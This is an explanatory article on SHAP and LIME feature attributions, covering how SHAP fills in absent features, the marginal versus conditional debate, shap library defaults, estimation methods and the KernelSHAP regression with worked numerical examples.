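# SHAP's implicit data distribution and the difficulty of separating its surrogate model from its sampling scheme

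## What SHAP and LIME do, and why one study left SHAP out

SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations) explains single predictions of machine-learning models. Given a trained model and one input, it assigns a signed number to each feature of that input, such as a loan applicant's income. The numbers add up to the difference between the model's output for this input and its average output. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, built the method on the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a payoff among players. Practitioners often try SHAP first to explain a black-box model, according to *Rule of Thumb* (2026). LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations) is a year older and also widely used. *Which LIME should I trust?* (Knab, Marton and colleagues, 2025) counted 21,343 papers that cited it by January 2025.

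SHAP and LIME feed inputs to a model and record its outputs, without looking inside it. Most of those inputs are synthetic rows of data that don't come from real applicants. The step that generates these rows is easy to find in LIME but harder to find in SHAP, which is roughly the reason two researchers at American Express gave in 2020 for leaving SHAP out of a benchmark.

### One prediction, one number per feature

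A feature attribution is a list of numbers, one per feature, for how much each feature contributed to a prediction. For a linear model $f(x)=\beta_0+\beta_1x_1+\dots+\beta_dx_d$, the obvious number for feature $i$ is $\beta_i x_i$. Chen, Covert and colleagues (2022), in *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions*, point out that this choice implicitly compares the feature with zero. Multiplying an income coefficient by an income of 92,000 dollars gives the difference between the applicant's prediction and the prediction for an otherwise identical person who earns nothing, which is rarely the comparison a lender has in mind. Any attribution compares the input with some reference, and the choice of reference affects the numbers.

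Most models that lenders now prefer are not linear and have no coefficients to read. Pratama and Tseng (2026), in *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives*, trained one such model on a dataset of 32,581 consumer loan applications. One of their applicants is 34, rents, earns 92,000 dollars a year and wants to borrow the same amount for a business venture. The model puts the probability of default at 0.94. The attribution gives the loan amount +0.33, by far the largest score. The venture purpose gets −0.07, income −0.06 and age −0.01, so these three pulled the predicted risk down a little. (The scores average rescaled SHAP and LIME results, so their signs and relative sizes matter, but they are not percentage points of risk.)

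Averaging two methods is sensible if they roughly agree. Across the explained applicants, SHAP and LIME shared eight of their top ten features but agreed much less on the order. LIME ranked owning a home first, while SHAP ranked it eleventh. Pratama and Tseng ran SHAP on 100 applicants and LIME on 50, so the choice of applicants may account for some of the difference. The rest could come from how each method turns model outputs into scores, or from the synthetic applicants each method feeds to the model. Separating these two causes would require changing one while holding the other fixed.

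### LIME: generate, label, fit

That is straightforward with LIME, because it belongs to a family of two-step methods, which Lahiri and Edakunni (2020) describe in *Accurate and Intuitive Contextual Explanations using Linear Model Trees*. First, a data generator produces synthetic inputs near $x$, the instance whose prediction needs explaining, and the black-box model $f$ labels them. Second, one fits a simple model $g$, the surrogate, to those labels. If $g$ is linear, its coefficients serve as the attribution. The fidelity of $g$ on any set of test inputs is measured by the share of $f$'s labels it matches, or by its average error against $f$.

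Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, the original LIME paper, write the second step as a minimisation:

$$\min_{g}\; L(f,g,\pi_x)+\Omega(g), \qquad L=\sum_{z}\pi_x(z)\,\bigl(f(z)-g(z')\bigr)^2$$

Here $z$ is a synthetic input and $z'$ is its simplified version, a string of ones and zeros marking which parts of $x$ remain. The weight $\pi_x(z)$ shrinks as $z$ gets further from $x$, so nearby points count for more. The term $\Omega(g)$ penalises the complexity of $g$. In practice, Ribeiro and colleagues cap the number of features, pick that many with lasso (a regression that sets most coefficients to zero), and then fit the feature weights by least squares.

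For text, LIME's generator deletes words at random. Tabular data needs a different method, because a value such as an applicant's income can't simply be deleted. *Target-Model Skill in Explainable AI* (Burger, 2026) reports that LIME's code perturbs numerical columns with Gaussian noise scaled to the training data and draws categories according to how often they occur. Lahiri and Edakunni call LIME's sampling uniform, which fits the text version better than the tabular one, but they are right that it treats the features as independent.

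Burger also shows that anyone can test the generator's effect in LIME by replacing it alone. For 250 predictions on census data, Burger kept LIME's weighting and fitting but supplied the synthetic inputs from outside, starting with neighbourhoods of real records. Shuffling every column of such a neighbourhood, which keeps each column's values but breaks the links between columns, changed the top-ranked feature in 20.4% of cases. Some of that is noise, since a fresh draw from the same records changed it in 8%. The surrogate's squared error on held-out people hardly changed (0.0066 against 0.0064), so the generator can alter an explanation with little effect on its fidelity.

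### The Shapley value

SHAP starts from a different place. In the early 1950s the mathematician Lloyd Shapley considered games in which players earn a payoff together and then have to divide it. Call any group of players a coalition $S$, and let the value function $v(S)$ give the payoff that this group could earn without the others. With $M$ players, player $j$ receives

$$\phi_j=\sum_{S\,\not\ni\, j}\frac{|S|!\,(M-|S|-1)!}{M!}\,\bigl(v(S\cup\{j\})-v(S)\bigr)$$

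where the sum runs over all coalitions without $j$, including the empty one. The bracket is what $j$ adds by joining $S$. The fraction in front is the share of all possible arrival orders in which exactly the members of $S$ arrive before $j$. In other words, let the players walk in one at a time, credit each with the change they cause on arrival, and average over every order.

The case for this rule is that no other rule satisfies four conditions at once. Aas, Jullum and Løland (2019), in *Explaining individual predictions when features are dependent*, give them as:

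- Efficiency: the shares add up to the whole payoff, apart from anything the empty coalition already had.
- Symmetry: two players who add the same amount to every coalition get the same share.
- Dummy player: a player who adds nothing to any coalition gets nothing.
- Linearity: if two games are added together, each player's shares add too, and multiplying a game by a constant multiplies the shares.

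Other lists of the axioms look different but have much the same content. The Encyclopedia of Mathematics' *Shapley value* has only three axioms because its version of efficiency already implies that dummy players get nothing.

A game with two features takes a minute to work through. Suppose a model predicts default from income and loan amount only. With neither known, its average output is 0.20. Knowing just this applicant's income gives 0.10, knowing just the loan amount gives 0.60, and with both known the model outputs 0.40. (These figures are invented.) There are two orders, each with weight one half:

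| Order of arrival | Income adds | Loan amount adds |
|---|---|---|
| Income, then loan amount | 0.10 − 0.20 = −0.10 | 0.40 − 0.10 = +0.30 |
| Loan amount, then income | 0.40 − 0.60 = −0.20 | 0.60 − 0.20 = +0.40 |
| Average (the Shapley value) | −0.15 | +0.35 |

The two shares sum to +0.20, the difference between the average output of 0.20 and this applicant's 0.40. Income lowers the risk more when the large loan amount is already included, and the averaging splits that interaction between the two features.

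### From a game to a prediction

SHAP applies this arithmetic with features as players and the prediction as the payoff. The middle values in the example, 0.10 and 0.60, are difficult to obtain because a trained model usually cannot run with the loan amount left blank. Chen and colleagues point out that a machine-learning model becomes a coalitional game only once someone decides what an absent feature means.

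SHAP's usual answer is to fill the blanks with draws from some distribution $r$, the reference distribution, and average:

$$v(S)=\mathbb{E}_{r}\bigl[f(x_S,\,z_{\bar S})\bigr]$$

The features in $S$ keep their values from $x$, and $z_{\bar S}$ holds the values filled in for the other features. Each hybrid row is a synthetic input, even though the formula for $\phi_j$ contains no explicit sampling step.

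The Shapley values depend on the choice of $r$. Suppose the 0.10 came from filling in loan amounts taken from all applicants. If people on this applicant's income tend to ask for larger loans, filling in only their amounts might give 0.18 instead. With the other three values unchanged, income's share would move from −0.15 to −0.11 and the loan amount's from +0.35 to +0.31, even though the model, the applicant and the Shapley formula are the same. Both answers satisfy all four axioms, because the axioms constrain how to divide up a game but not which game to choose.

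SHAP and LIME also compare a prediction with different baselines, which complicates any comparison between the two methods. Aas and colleagues use the example of the probability that a particular driver will crash. Shapley values explain the difference between that probability and the average over all licensed drivers, while LIME's scores explain how it differs from an average over drivers similar to this one.

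### The reason for leaving SHAP out

Lahiri and Edakunni, of American Express's AI lab in Bangalore, proposed an alternative to LIME that replaces both of its parts. A neural network generates the synthetic inputs, and the surrogate is a decision tree with a linear model in each leaf. Because they had changed both parts, they tested surrogates and data generators separately as well as together, comparing against LIME and two rule-based methods. They discuss SHAP as earlier work but leave it out of their measurements. Their only justification is one sentence, which calls SHAP's surrogate and its generative distribution "difficult to separate as SHAP implicitly creates these". They give no derivation and report no failed attempt to separate the two.

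Earlier in the same paper, though, they do separate SHAP's surrogate from its sampling scheme. An overview table lists the surrogate as a generalised linear regression and the sampling as drawing from the marginal distribution, which means that missing values are filled in without regard to the known ones. The surrogate label is slightly off, since Lundberg and Lee use an ordinary linear function of on/off variables, but the table still shows that they could identify the two parts.

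The sentence may have been a practical complaint, since two parts can be easy to identify but hard to separate. Lahiri and Edakunni extracted LIME's synthetic inputs through its programming interface and passed them to other surrogates. Perhaps they found no equivalent set to extract from SHAP. The literature was also of limited use. Aas and colleagues remark that the 2017 paper presented KernelSHAP, the version of SHAP that runs a regression over coalitions, without full detail, and they got much of their information on the regression from Lundberg personally. Even so, a practical obstacle would not justify leaving SHAP out of every test, because at least one test needed only attribution scores.

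A year earlier, Aas and colleagues had also divided KernelSHAP into "two separate parts", one that computes Shapley values once $v$ is known and one that estimates $v$. They kept the first and replaced the second. This is good evidence that parts of SHAP can be separated, but it does not settle the matter, because their division is not obviously the one that Lahiri and Edakunni needed. The part that estimates $v$ uses the synthetic inputs, but it also averages over them before any regression begins.

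Lahiri and Edakunni's suggestion that SHAP could count as a generalisation of LIME raises a similar doubt, because Lundberg and Lee derive the relationship the other way round. They take LIME's objective, set the complexity penalty $\Omega$ to zero, keep the squared loss and choose one particular weighting of coalitions, and the solution is then the Shapley values. KernelSHAP is thus a special case of LIME. Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020), in *Explaining by Removing*, likewise find that LIME generalises several attribution methods. The direction matters because a special case of LIME should inherit LIME's structure, with an identifiable surrogate, set of weights and source of inputs.

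Covert and colleagues describe 26 explanation methods by how each removes features, which model behaviour it explains and how it summarises the results. They recombined these choices to build more than 60 new methods, so the choices are at least partly separable. But SHAP's summary is the Shapley value, and it is debatable whether this counts as a surrogate. Of the 24 algorithms that Chen and colleagues survey, only five use a weighted regression. The others compute their scores in other ways, such as averaging over feature orderings or exploiting the structure of decision trees. These algorithms never fit a linear surrogate, though their results can be interpreted as one.

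Which parts of SHAP can someone change while holding the rest fixed, and is the linear surrogate one of them? If only some parts can be changed separately, what must a comparison of SHAP and LIME keep equal for a difference in their scores to be meaningful?

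## How SHAP fills in absent features

SHAP's counterpart to LIME's data generator is the choice of values for absent features in the value function $v(S)$. The 2017 paper defines SHAP with one way of choosing these values and then simplifies it. The most widely used software computes the simplified version.

### From a definition to something computable

Because most models can't run with blanks, Lundberg and Lee define $v(S)$ as a conditional expectation, which they then simplify twice:

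$$
\begin{aligned}
v(S) &= \mathbb{E}\bigl[f(z)\mid z_S=x_S\bigr]\\
&= \mathbb{E}_{z_{\bar S}\mid x_S}\bigl[f(x_S,z_{\bar S})\bigr]\\
&\approx \mathbb{E}_{z_{\bar S}}\bigl[f(x_S,z_{\bar S})\bigr]\\
&\approx f\bigl(x_S,\mathbb{E}[z_{\bar S}]\bigr)
\end{aligned}
$$

The first line averages the model's output over all rows $z$ that share the known values of $x$. The second line rewrites this average to show where the absent values come from. If the loan amount is absent, its values come from people with the same income as the applicant.

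The third line takes them from all applicants instead. The two averages agree if the features are independent, which is rarely true of income and loan size.

The fourth line averages the absent features before applying the model, so $f$ runs only once per coalition, on a row with each absent feature set to its mean. This adds no error if $f$ is linear, but otherwise the error can be large. For example, if $f(x)=x_1^2$ and $x_1$ has a standard normal distribution, the average output is 1, but the output at the average input is 0. Lundberg and Lee place LIME's treatment of absent features on this last line. For images, for instance, LIME replaces a hidden patch with an average of neighbouring pixels.

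Lundberg and Lee call independence and linearity "optional assumptions" that simplify the computation. For a linear model with weights $w_i$, the third line gives a closed form, $\phi_i=w_i(x_i-\mathbb{E}[x_i])$, which is the weight times the feature's distance from its mean. (They set the remaining constant to the model's intercept. In general it has to be the average prediction, or the total does not add up to $f(x)$.)

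### Four ways to fill the blanks

Later authors mostly treat these lines as competing definitions of $v$. *On the Computational Tractability of the (Many) Shapley Values* (Marzouk, Bassan and colleagues, 2025) describes three of them, and decision trees allow a fourth.

- A single baseline: $v(S)=f(x_S,b_{\bar S})$, where $b$ is one fixed row, such as an average applicant.
- The marginal distribution: $v(S)=\mathbb{E}_{z\sim r}[f(x_S,z_{\bar S})]$, where $z$ is a row drawn without regard to $x$. Many sources call this interventional SHAP.
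- The conditional distribution: $v(S)=\mathbb{E}_{z\sim r}[f(z)\mid z_S=x_S]$, also called observational.
- The tree's own branches: $v(S)=G(\text{root})$, where $G$ works down the tree by the rule below.

$$
G(n)=\begin{cases}
\text{the leaf's output} & \text{if } n \text{ is a leaf}\\
G(\text{the child that } x \text{ falls into}) & \text{if } n \text{ splits on a feature in } S\\
\frac{N_L}{N}\,G(L)+\frac{N_R}{N}\,G(R) & \text{otherwise}
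\end{cases}
$$

Here $N$, $N_L$ and $N_R$ count the training rows that reached the node and its two children $L$ and $R$. A tree library stores these counts with the model, so this option needs no separate data.

The marginal $v$ is an average of baseline $v$'s, one for each background row $b$. Shapley values are linear in $v$, so marginal attributions are the same average of the baseline attributions for each row.

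"Marginal" can also mean two things. The marginal option in shapiq, another Python library for Shapley values, can take all the absent values from one background row, which preserves the dependence among absent features but removes their dependence on the known ones. It can also shuffle each column separately, which removes both kinds of dependence.

An invented example shows how all of these differ. The model is a tree that outputs 1 if an applicant rents and has missed a payment, and 0 otherwise. It splits first on renting and then, among renters, on missed payments. Of 100 training applicants, 40 rent and have missed a payment, 10 only rent, 10 have only missed a payment, and 40 have done neither. The applicant to explain rents and has missed a payment.

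| How to fill the blanks | Nothing known | Renting known | Missed payment known | Credit for renting | Credit for missed payment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline applicant with neither | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Marginal, whole rows | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Marginal, columns shuffled | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.375 | 0.375 |
| Conditional | 0.40 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| The tree's branches | 0.40 | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.15 |

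The two features play identical roles in the function and the data, and four of the five methods give them equal credit. The fifth, which uses the tree's branches, gives renting three times as much credit as the missed payment, only because renting is at the root. When renting is known, the branch counts give a conditional frequency (40 of the 50 renters have missed a payment). When only the missed payment is known, the method uses the overall share of renters at the root, which is a marginal frequency. A tree that split on missed payments first would make the same predictions but reverse the credit. The credit therefore depends on the order of the tree's splits as well as on the function, which is a poor property for an explanation of predictions.

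### A feature that the model ignores

The marginal and conditional options happen to agree on the final credit in that table, but they can differ sharply. Let $f(x)=x_1$, so that the second feature has no effect on the output, and let $x=(1,1)$. If both features are standard normal with a correlation of 0.8, the expected value of one given the other is 0.8 times the known value.

| Known features | Marginal $v$ | Conditional $v$ |
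|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 |
| $x_1$ only | 1 | 1 |
| $x_2$ only | 0 | 0.8 |
| Both | 1 | 1 |

Only the third row differs. Averaging over the two orders of arrival, the marginal choice gives

$$\phi_1=\tfrac12(1-0)+\tfrac12(1-0)=1,\qquad \phi_2=\tfrac12(0-0)+\tfrac12(1-1)=0,$$

and the conditional choice gives

$$\phi_1=\tfrac12(1-0)+\tfrac12(1-0.8)=0.6,\qquad \phi_2=\tfrac12(0.8-0)+\tfrac12(1-1)=0.4.$$

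Under the conditional choice, a feature that $f$ ignores gets 40% of the credit. The result is stranger at $x=(0,1)$, where the model's output equals its average of 0, so there is nothing to explain. The marginal attributions are both 0, but the conditional ones are −0.4 and +0.4. Knowing $x_2=1$ raises the expected output to 0.8, and learning $x_1=0$ brings it back to 0.

### Which choice is right?

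Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2020), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, argue for the marginal choice on causal grounds. Setting one of a model's inputs leaves the others unchanged, however strongly the features correlate in the population. On this view, the right quantity is the expected output after an intervention that sets the known features to their values, written with Judea Pearl's "do" operator. Here that quantity is $\mathbb{E}[f(X)\mid do(X_2=1)]=0$. Conditioning on $X_2=1$ instead gives $x_2$ credit because people with a high $x_2$ tend to have a high $x_1$, even though the model never uses $x_2$. According to Whitehouse, Sawarni and Syrgkanis (2026), in *Statistical Inference and Learning for Shapley Additive Explanations (SHAP)*, Lundberg and Lee later adopted this view and recommended the marginal value function in a 2020 paper.

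The standard objection to marginal sampling is that replacing some of an applicant's features without regard to the rest produces applicants who could not exist, such as a 20-year-old with 30 years in the same job. The model's output for such a row is an unchecked extrapolation. Aas and colleagues replaced KernelSHAP's marginal sampling for roughly this reason. Frye and colleagues, in *Shapley explainability on the data manifold*, add that marginal attributions can hide a model's dependence on a sensitive attribute.

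If the correlation in the example is raised to 1, $x_2$ becomes a perfect copy of $x_1$, and the models $f=x_1$ and $f=x_2$ agree on every row that can occur. The marginal choice gives all the credit to $x_1$ in the first model and to $x_2$ in the second, while the conditional choice splits it equally in both. If $x_1$ were a protected characteristic and $x_2$ its proxy, a lender could replace $x_1$ with $x_2$ in its model without changing any decision, and the marginal score of the protected characteristic would fall to zero.

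A defender of the marginal choice can accept all of this. The second model doesn't use the protected column, and someone checking which columns a model uses needs to know that. Whether its decisions fall more heavily on one group is a separate question, answerable by comparing decisions across groups. This seems a fair reply for auditing, but the defender thereby concedes that marginal attributions depend on how $f$ behaves on rows that never occur, because the two models differ only on those rows.

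Sundararajan and Najmi (2020), in *The many Shapley values for model explanation*, use the axioms to argue against the conditional choice. Under the dummy axiom, a player that adds nothing to the game gets nothing. In the running example, $x_2$ has no effect on $f$, but it gets credit because it raises $v$ from 0 to 0.8 in the conditional game. This satisfies the axiom but violates a stronger condition, which most users probably think the axiom guarantees, that a feature with no effect on $f$ should get nothing. Sundararajan and Najmi prefer a single baseline, which satisfies the stronger condition, although someone still has to choose the baseline.

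In *Explaining by Removing*, Covert and colleagues justify the conditional choice in terms of information. If $f(x)$ is the best prediction of the outcome from all the features, then the conditional $v(S)$ is the best prediction from the features in $S$ alone. In the example, 0.8 is the best prediction for someone who knows only $x_2$. The marginal $v(S)$ can't be interpreted this way when features are dependent.

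These arguments mostly concern different questions. Chen, Janizek, Lundberg and Lee take a similar position in *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (2020), where they argue that the choice depends on the application. They favor the marginal choice in credit scoring, where an applicant who wants a lower risk score needs to know which inputs would change it, and the conditional choice in biology, where a researcher uses a model to find out which genes carry information about a disease. In the running example, changing $x_2$ would not change the applicant's score, but a researcher who could measure only $x_2$ would benefit from knowing that it predicts the output.

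The marginal choice is harder to defend when the aim is to learn about the world. A fitted model returns a number for any row, so its marginal $v$ always exists. Whitehouse and colleagues want to explain the true relationship between features and outcome, which nobody can estimate where there are no data. Their confidence intervals therefore assume that the hybrid rows are not too much more common under the marginal distribution than in reality. Formally, the ratio of the two densities must have a finite moment of order slightly above two. They call this condition mild, but a short calculation shows that two standard normal features meet it only if their correlation is below 0.5 in absolute value. The running example has a correlation of 0.8, so it does not meet the condition.

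Convention doesn't settle which formulation to use, because two papers from February 2026 disagree about what the convention is. Olsen and Christensen (2026), in *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models*, write that the conditional formulation "has become standard in Shapley value-based explainability". Whitehouse and colleagues write that the marginal one "has proven dominant over the original, conditional one". The conditional formula is the original definition, and Marzouk and colleagues report that earlier work on the complexity of SHAP dealt mainly with it. But Whitehouse and colleagues also point to the most widely used software, where the marginal formulation is clearly dominant.

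### What the shap library does

SHAP's accompanying Python library, shap, offers several "explainers", which are algorithms for computing or approximating the attributions. Many of them take a "masker", a function that receives $x$ and a coalition and returns the filled-in rows on which to run $f$. If the user supplies a table of background data instead of a masker, the library uses the marginal choice.

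| Explainer | What it does with absent features |
|---|---|
| shap.TreeExplainer | Marginal if the user supplies background data, otherwise the tree's own branches |
| shap.KernelExplainer | Marginal, or a single baseline if the background data has one row |
| shap.SamplingExplainer | Marginal, with random draws from the background data |
| shap.PermutationExplainer | Depends on the masker, marginal if given a table |
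| shap.ExactExplainer | Depends on the masker, marginal if given a table |
| shap.LinearExplainer | Depends on the masker, marginal if given a table, conditional on request |
| shap.DeepExplainer | Marginal, approximated with rules specific to neural networks |
| shap.GradientExplainer | No coalitions: averages gradients between $x$ and background rows |

Since version 0.47, released in March 2025, the tree explainer's default setting has been "auto", which uses the marginal method if the user supplies background data and the tree's branches if not. *Understanding Interventional TreeSHAP*, a 2022 paper that proves how the marginal algorithm works, already describes that method as the default when users supply background data. So two analysts who explain the same tree model can get different attributions, as in the renting example, because one of them left out the optional background data.

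Users must explicitly choose conditional attributions. The masker shap.maskers.Impute uses correlations to fill in absent features from the observed ones. For linear models, SHAP's *Math behind LinearExplainer with correlation feature perturbation* derives conditional attributions by assuming that the features follow a multivariate normal distribution, as they do in the running example. A linear model needs only the conditional mean of each absent feature, so the means and covariances of the data are enough. A third masker, shap.maskers.Partition, groups correlated features into a hierarchy that restricts which coalitions the game allows, but it still fills in absent features from the background data without regard to the known values.

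The SHAP library's documentation describes the deep-learning explainer as approximating "the conditional expectations of SHAP values" with background samples. Those samples are the same for every $x$, so the explainer uses the marginal expectation from the third line of Lundberg and Lee's derivation, not the conditional expectation from the first. The page on linear models distinguishes the two more clearly. It describes the marginal option as "true to the model" and the conditional one as "true to the data", and says that only the marginal option gives credit only to features the model uses.

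The amount of background data is also a choice that users may not notice. By default, the standard masker, shap.maskers.Independent, subsamples any background dataset larger than 100 rows down to 100. According to SHAP's *Release notes* (2026), version 0.52.0 of May 2026 added a log message when this happens, but at the INFO level, which Python hides by default. The notes for the next version, 0.53, a release candidate, list no change to how SHAP fills in absent features.

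### Estimating a conditional expectation

One reason for the marginal default is that it's easy. Any table of rows will do, whereas the conditional choice requires knowing how the absent features behave given every possible set of known ones. Olsen and Christensen sort the ways of estimating this into six classes. The first four draw $K$ sets of values for the absent features, run $f$ on the $K$ hybrid rows and average the outputs:

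- Independence methods assume the problem away and draw from the marginal distribution.
- Empirical methods draw from training rows that resemble $x$ on the known features.
- Parametric methods assume a family of distributions, such as the multivariate normal, and work out the conditional distribution by formula. In the running example, $x_1$ given $x_2=1$ is normal with mean 0.8 and variance 0.36.
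- Generative methods train a flexible model, such as a variational autoencoder (a neural network that learns to produce realistic data), to supply the absent values.

The documentation of shapr, an R package that implements the approach of Aas and colleagues, recommends a variant of the parametric class for features that are far from normally distributed. This variant keeps each feature's observed distribution and uses a normal model only for the dependence between features. The package overview describes shapr's results as more accurate approximations to "the true Shapley values", which assumes the conditional definition. Someone who favours the marginal definition would say that KernelSHAP already samples from the right distribution.

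The last two classes use regression and draw nothing. They rely on the fact that an expected value is the number that minimises the average squared error:

$$\mathbb{E}[f(z)\mid z_S=x_S]=\arg\min_{c}\;\mathbb{E}\bigl[(f(z)-c)^2\mid z_S=x_S\bigr]$$

One can estimate $v(S)$ by running $f$ on the training rows and fitting a regression that predicts its outputs from only the columns in $S$. The regression's prediction at $x_S$ is the estimate. In the running example, regressing $x_1$ on $x_2$ gives a slope of about 0.8 and a prediction of about 0.8 at $x_2=1$. This version of SHAP never runs $f$ on a hybrid row, so there are no synthetic inputs to extract. It still estimates the same $v$ as the sampling methods, and its Shapley values have the same meaning.

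Separate regression fits a new model for each coalition. It resembles Shapley regression values, an older method that Lundberg and Lee discuss, which retrains the original model on every subset of features. Unlike the older method, which predicts the real outcomes, separate regression predicts $f$'s outputs.

The other class has a confusing name, surrogate regression. It fits one model for all coalitions at once, on copies of the training rows with the absent features set to zero and extra columns to mark which ones are absent. With three features, each row becomes six, one for every coalition except the empty and the full one. This model is used only to estimate $v(S)$, and nobody interprets its coefficients. It is separate from the surrogate $g$ that serves as the explanation. Olsen and Christensen concede that "amortized regression" might be a more accurate name, but keep the old one for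 consistency with earlier work.

Separate regression is usually the more accurate of the two, but the number of models doubles with every added feature. With 14 features it takes 16,382 of them, which until recently ruled out large neural networks. Olsen and Christensen get around this with TabPFN, a neural network that its developers trained in advance on more than 100 million artificial datasets. TabPFN takes a labelled table as part of its input and predicts the labels of new rows in one pass, with no further training. (The artificial datasets taught TabPFN how to do regression in general. The model $f$ never runs on them.)

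Olsen and Christensen first tested TabPFN where they could compute the right answer, using eight normally distributed features with correlations between neighbouring features of 0, 0.3, 0.5 or 0.9. They fitted a smooth model $f$ with interactions to 1,000 rows and explained 250 others. Parametric methods did best, partly because their assumption about the distribution was true. These methods got notably worse when Olsen and Christensen switched to a different distribution. TabPFN was the best of the regression methods in both classes. A single pass did almost as well as averaging eight and cut the total time from 210 to 64 seconds. TabPFN clearly failed only when they gave it the complete training table and then asked for predictions with whole columns missing. It did much better when the training table already had such gaps.

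The true Shapley values are unknown for real data, so the comparison uses a score proposed by Frye and colleagues, the average squared difference between $f(x)$ and the estimated $v(S)$ over all coalitions and test rows. Lower scores are better. The table compares the independence method, which is the marginal choice, with separate regression using TabPFN version 2, averaged over eight passes.

| Dataset | Features | Average correlation | Independence | TabPFN |
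|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abalone, continuous features | 7 | 0.89 | 8.679 | 1.135 |
| Abalone, all features | 8 | 0.89 | 9.144 | 1.145 |
| Diabetes | 10 | 0.35 | 0.196 | 0.125 |
| Wine | 11 | 0.20 | 0.145 | 0.144 |
| Adult (census data) | 14 | 0.06 | 0.041 | 0.029 |

(The correlations leave out non-numerical features, so the figure for the census data understates how dependent its features are.)

The gap is very large on the abalone data, where most features are different measurements of the same shellfish, and disappears on the wine data. The conditional expectation is by definition the function of $x_S$ with the smallest squared error, so this score automatically favors it, and the table is not evidence against the marginal choice. In the running example, a perfect calculation of the marginal $v$ scores 0.5 and a perfect calculation of the conditional $v$ scores 0.18. The score is useful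 for ranking methods that all try to estimate the conditional $v$.

Among those methods, TabPFN did best on the first three datasets. On the full abalone data, its best version beat the previous leader, a variational autoencoder, by 3.3% and took about 4 minutes, compared with the autoencoder's 12 hours. The times are only loosely comparable, because TabPFN ran on a graphics card and the older methods on ordinary processors. Tree-based regressions did better on the last two datasets, where $f$ was also built from trees. Olsen and Christensen describe TabPFN as only slightly worse there. This is true on the census data, where TabPFN's error was 0.029 against 0.026, but on the wine data the tree-based regressions had an error of about 0.07 to 0.08, roughly half of TabPFN's.

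### What each choice costs

The difficulty of calculating SHAP values exactly depends heavily on the choice of reference distribution. Marzouk and colleagues classify many combinations of model, distribution and value function by this difficulty. Some allow an algorithm whose running time grows as a polynomial in the size of the problem. Others are NP-hard or worse, which means that the running time of every known algorithm grows much faster in the worst case.

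The gap in computational complexity is widest for decision trees, linear models and tree ensembles that predict a number. If the reference distribution is a finite table of background rows, baseline and marginal SHAP take polynomial time for these models, but conditional SHAP is NP-hard. The gap disappears if the features are independent, because marginal and conditional SHAP are then the same.

The linearity of Shapley values helps explain the contrast, because it lets a marginal calculation handle each background row separately and average the results. A conditional calculation has to find the rows that match $x$ on the known features, and those rows change with every coalition. With continuous features there is usually no exact match, so the estimators above have to rely on similarity, formulas or regression.

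Marzouk and colleagues also show that marginal attributions for these models remain fast to compute even when the reference distribution is much richer than a finite table. They use hidden Markov models, which generate a row from a sequence of unobserved states and can represent dependence between features. So a user who wants fast marginal attributions for a tree ensemble doesn't have to assume that the background features are independent.

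The choice of $v$ reduces computation much less for other models. Exact SHAP is hard to compute for tree ensembles that classify by majority vote. It is also hard for the neural networks that Marzouk and colleagues consider, even with a single baseline row, the simplest option. These are worst-case results about exact answers, and approximations can still be practical. Olsen and Christensen needed 11 hours to estimate every conditional $v(S)$ for 162 people in the census data with single-pass TabPFN, while the independence method took 71 minutes.

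## The regression inside KernelSHAP and its weights

Suppose we have chosen how to fill in absent features and computed $v(S)$ for every coalition. KernelSHAP turns these values into attributions by fitting a linear function to them. This function is SHAP's closest counterpart to LIME's surrogate.

### A linear function of on/off switches

The surrogate is

$$g(z')=\phi_0+\sum_{i=1}^{M}\phi_i z'_i$$

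where $z'_i$ is 1 if feature $i$ is present and 0 if it is absent. Its inputs are switches, not incomes or loan amounts. An applicant with four features has only 16 possible inputs, and $g$ makes no prediction for a different applicant. For the coalition of features 1 and 3, its output is $\phi_0+\phi_1+\phi_3$, which the regression compares with $v(\{1,3\})$.

Theorem 2 of Lundberg and Lee gives the weights that make LIME's regression, without its complexity penalty, return Shapley values. A coalition of $k$ out of $M$ features gets the weight

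$$\pi(k)=\frac{M-1}{\binom{M}{k}\,k\,(M-k)}.$$

This is the Shapley kernel. For four features it gives:

| Features present | Coalitions of this size | Weight of each | Total weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | infinite | infinite |
| 1 | 4 | 1/4 | 1 |
| 2 | 6 | 1/8 | 3/4 |
| 3 | 4 | 1/4 | 1 |
| 4 | 1 | infinite | infinite |

LIME's weights fall steadily as more features go missing, but the Shapley kernel is symmetric. A coalition with one feature present has the same weight as a coalition with one feature absent, and both have more weight than mid-sized coalitions. With ten features, a coalition of one has 70 times the weight of a coalition of five.

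The weights at the two ends are infinite because the formula divides by zero there. If $g$ missed $v$ by any amount on the empty or the full coalition, the total loss would be infinite, so the best $g$ must match both exactly:

$$\phi_0=v(\varnothing),\qquad \phi_0+\sum_i\phi_i=v(\text{all features})=f(x).$$

The infinite weights impose two constraints. Software can use these constraints to eliminate two of the unknowns before fitting the rest, as Lundberg and Lee suggest, or it can replace the infinite weights with a large number. Olsen and Jullum (2024), in *Improving the Weighting Strategy in KernelSHAP*, mention one million as a practical choice.

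### Why the coefficients are Shapley values

Two features are enough to see how it works. In the earlier default example, $v$ was 0.20 with nothing known, 0.10 with income, 0.60 with the loan amount and 0.40 with both. The constraints give $\phi_0=0.20$ and make the two attributions sum to 0.20. Each single feature has weight 1/2, so the regression minimises

$$\tfrac12(0.10-0.20-\phi_{\text{income}})^2+\tfrac12(0.60-0.20-\phi_{\text{loan}})^2.$$

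The solution is −0.15 for income and +0.35 for the loan amount, which matches the average over the two orders of arrival. The surrogate outputs 0.05 for income alone and 0.55 for the loan amount alone, both 0.05 too low.

*KernelSHAP-IQ* (2024) says the 2017 paper argued the general result "without formal proof", and Pelegrina, Duarte and Grabisch (2022), in *A k-additive Choquet integral-based approach to approximate the SHAP values*, complain of missing details. Lundberg and Lee put their proof in a supplement and acknowledge an equivalent result in econometrics. The result is correct and has a short, direct derivation.

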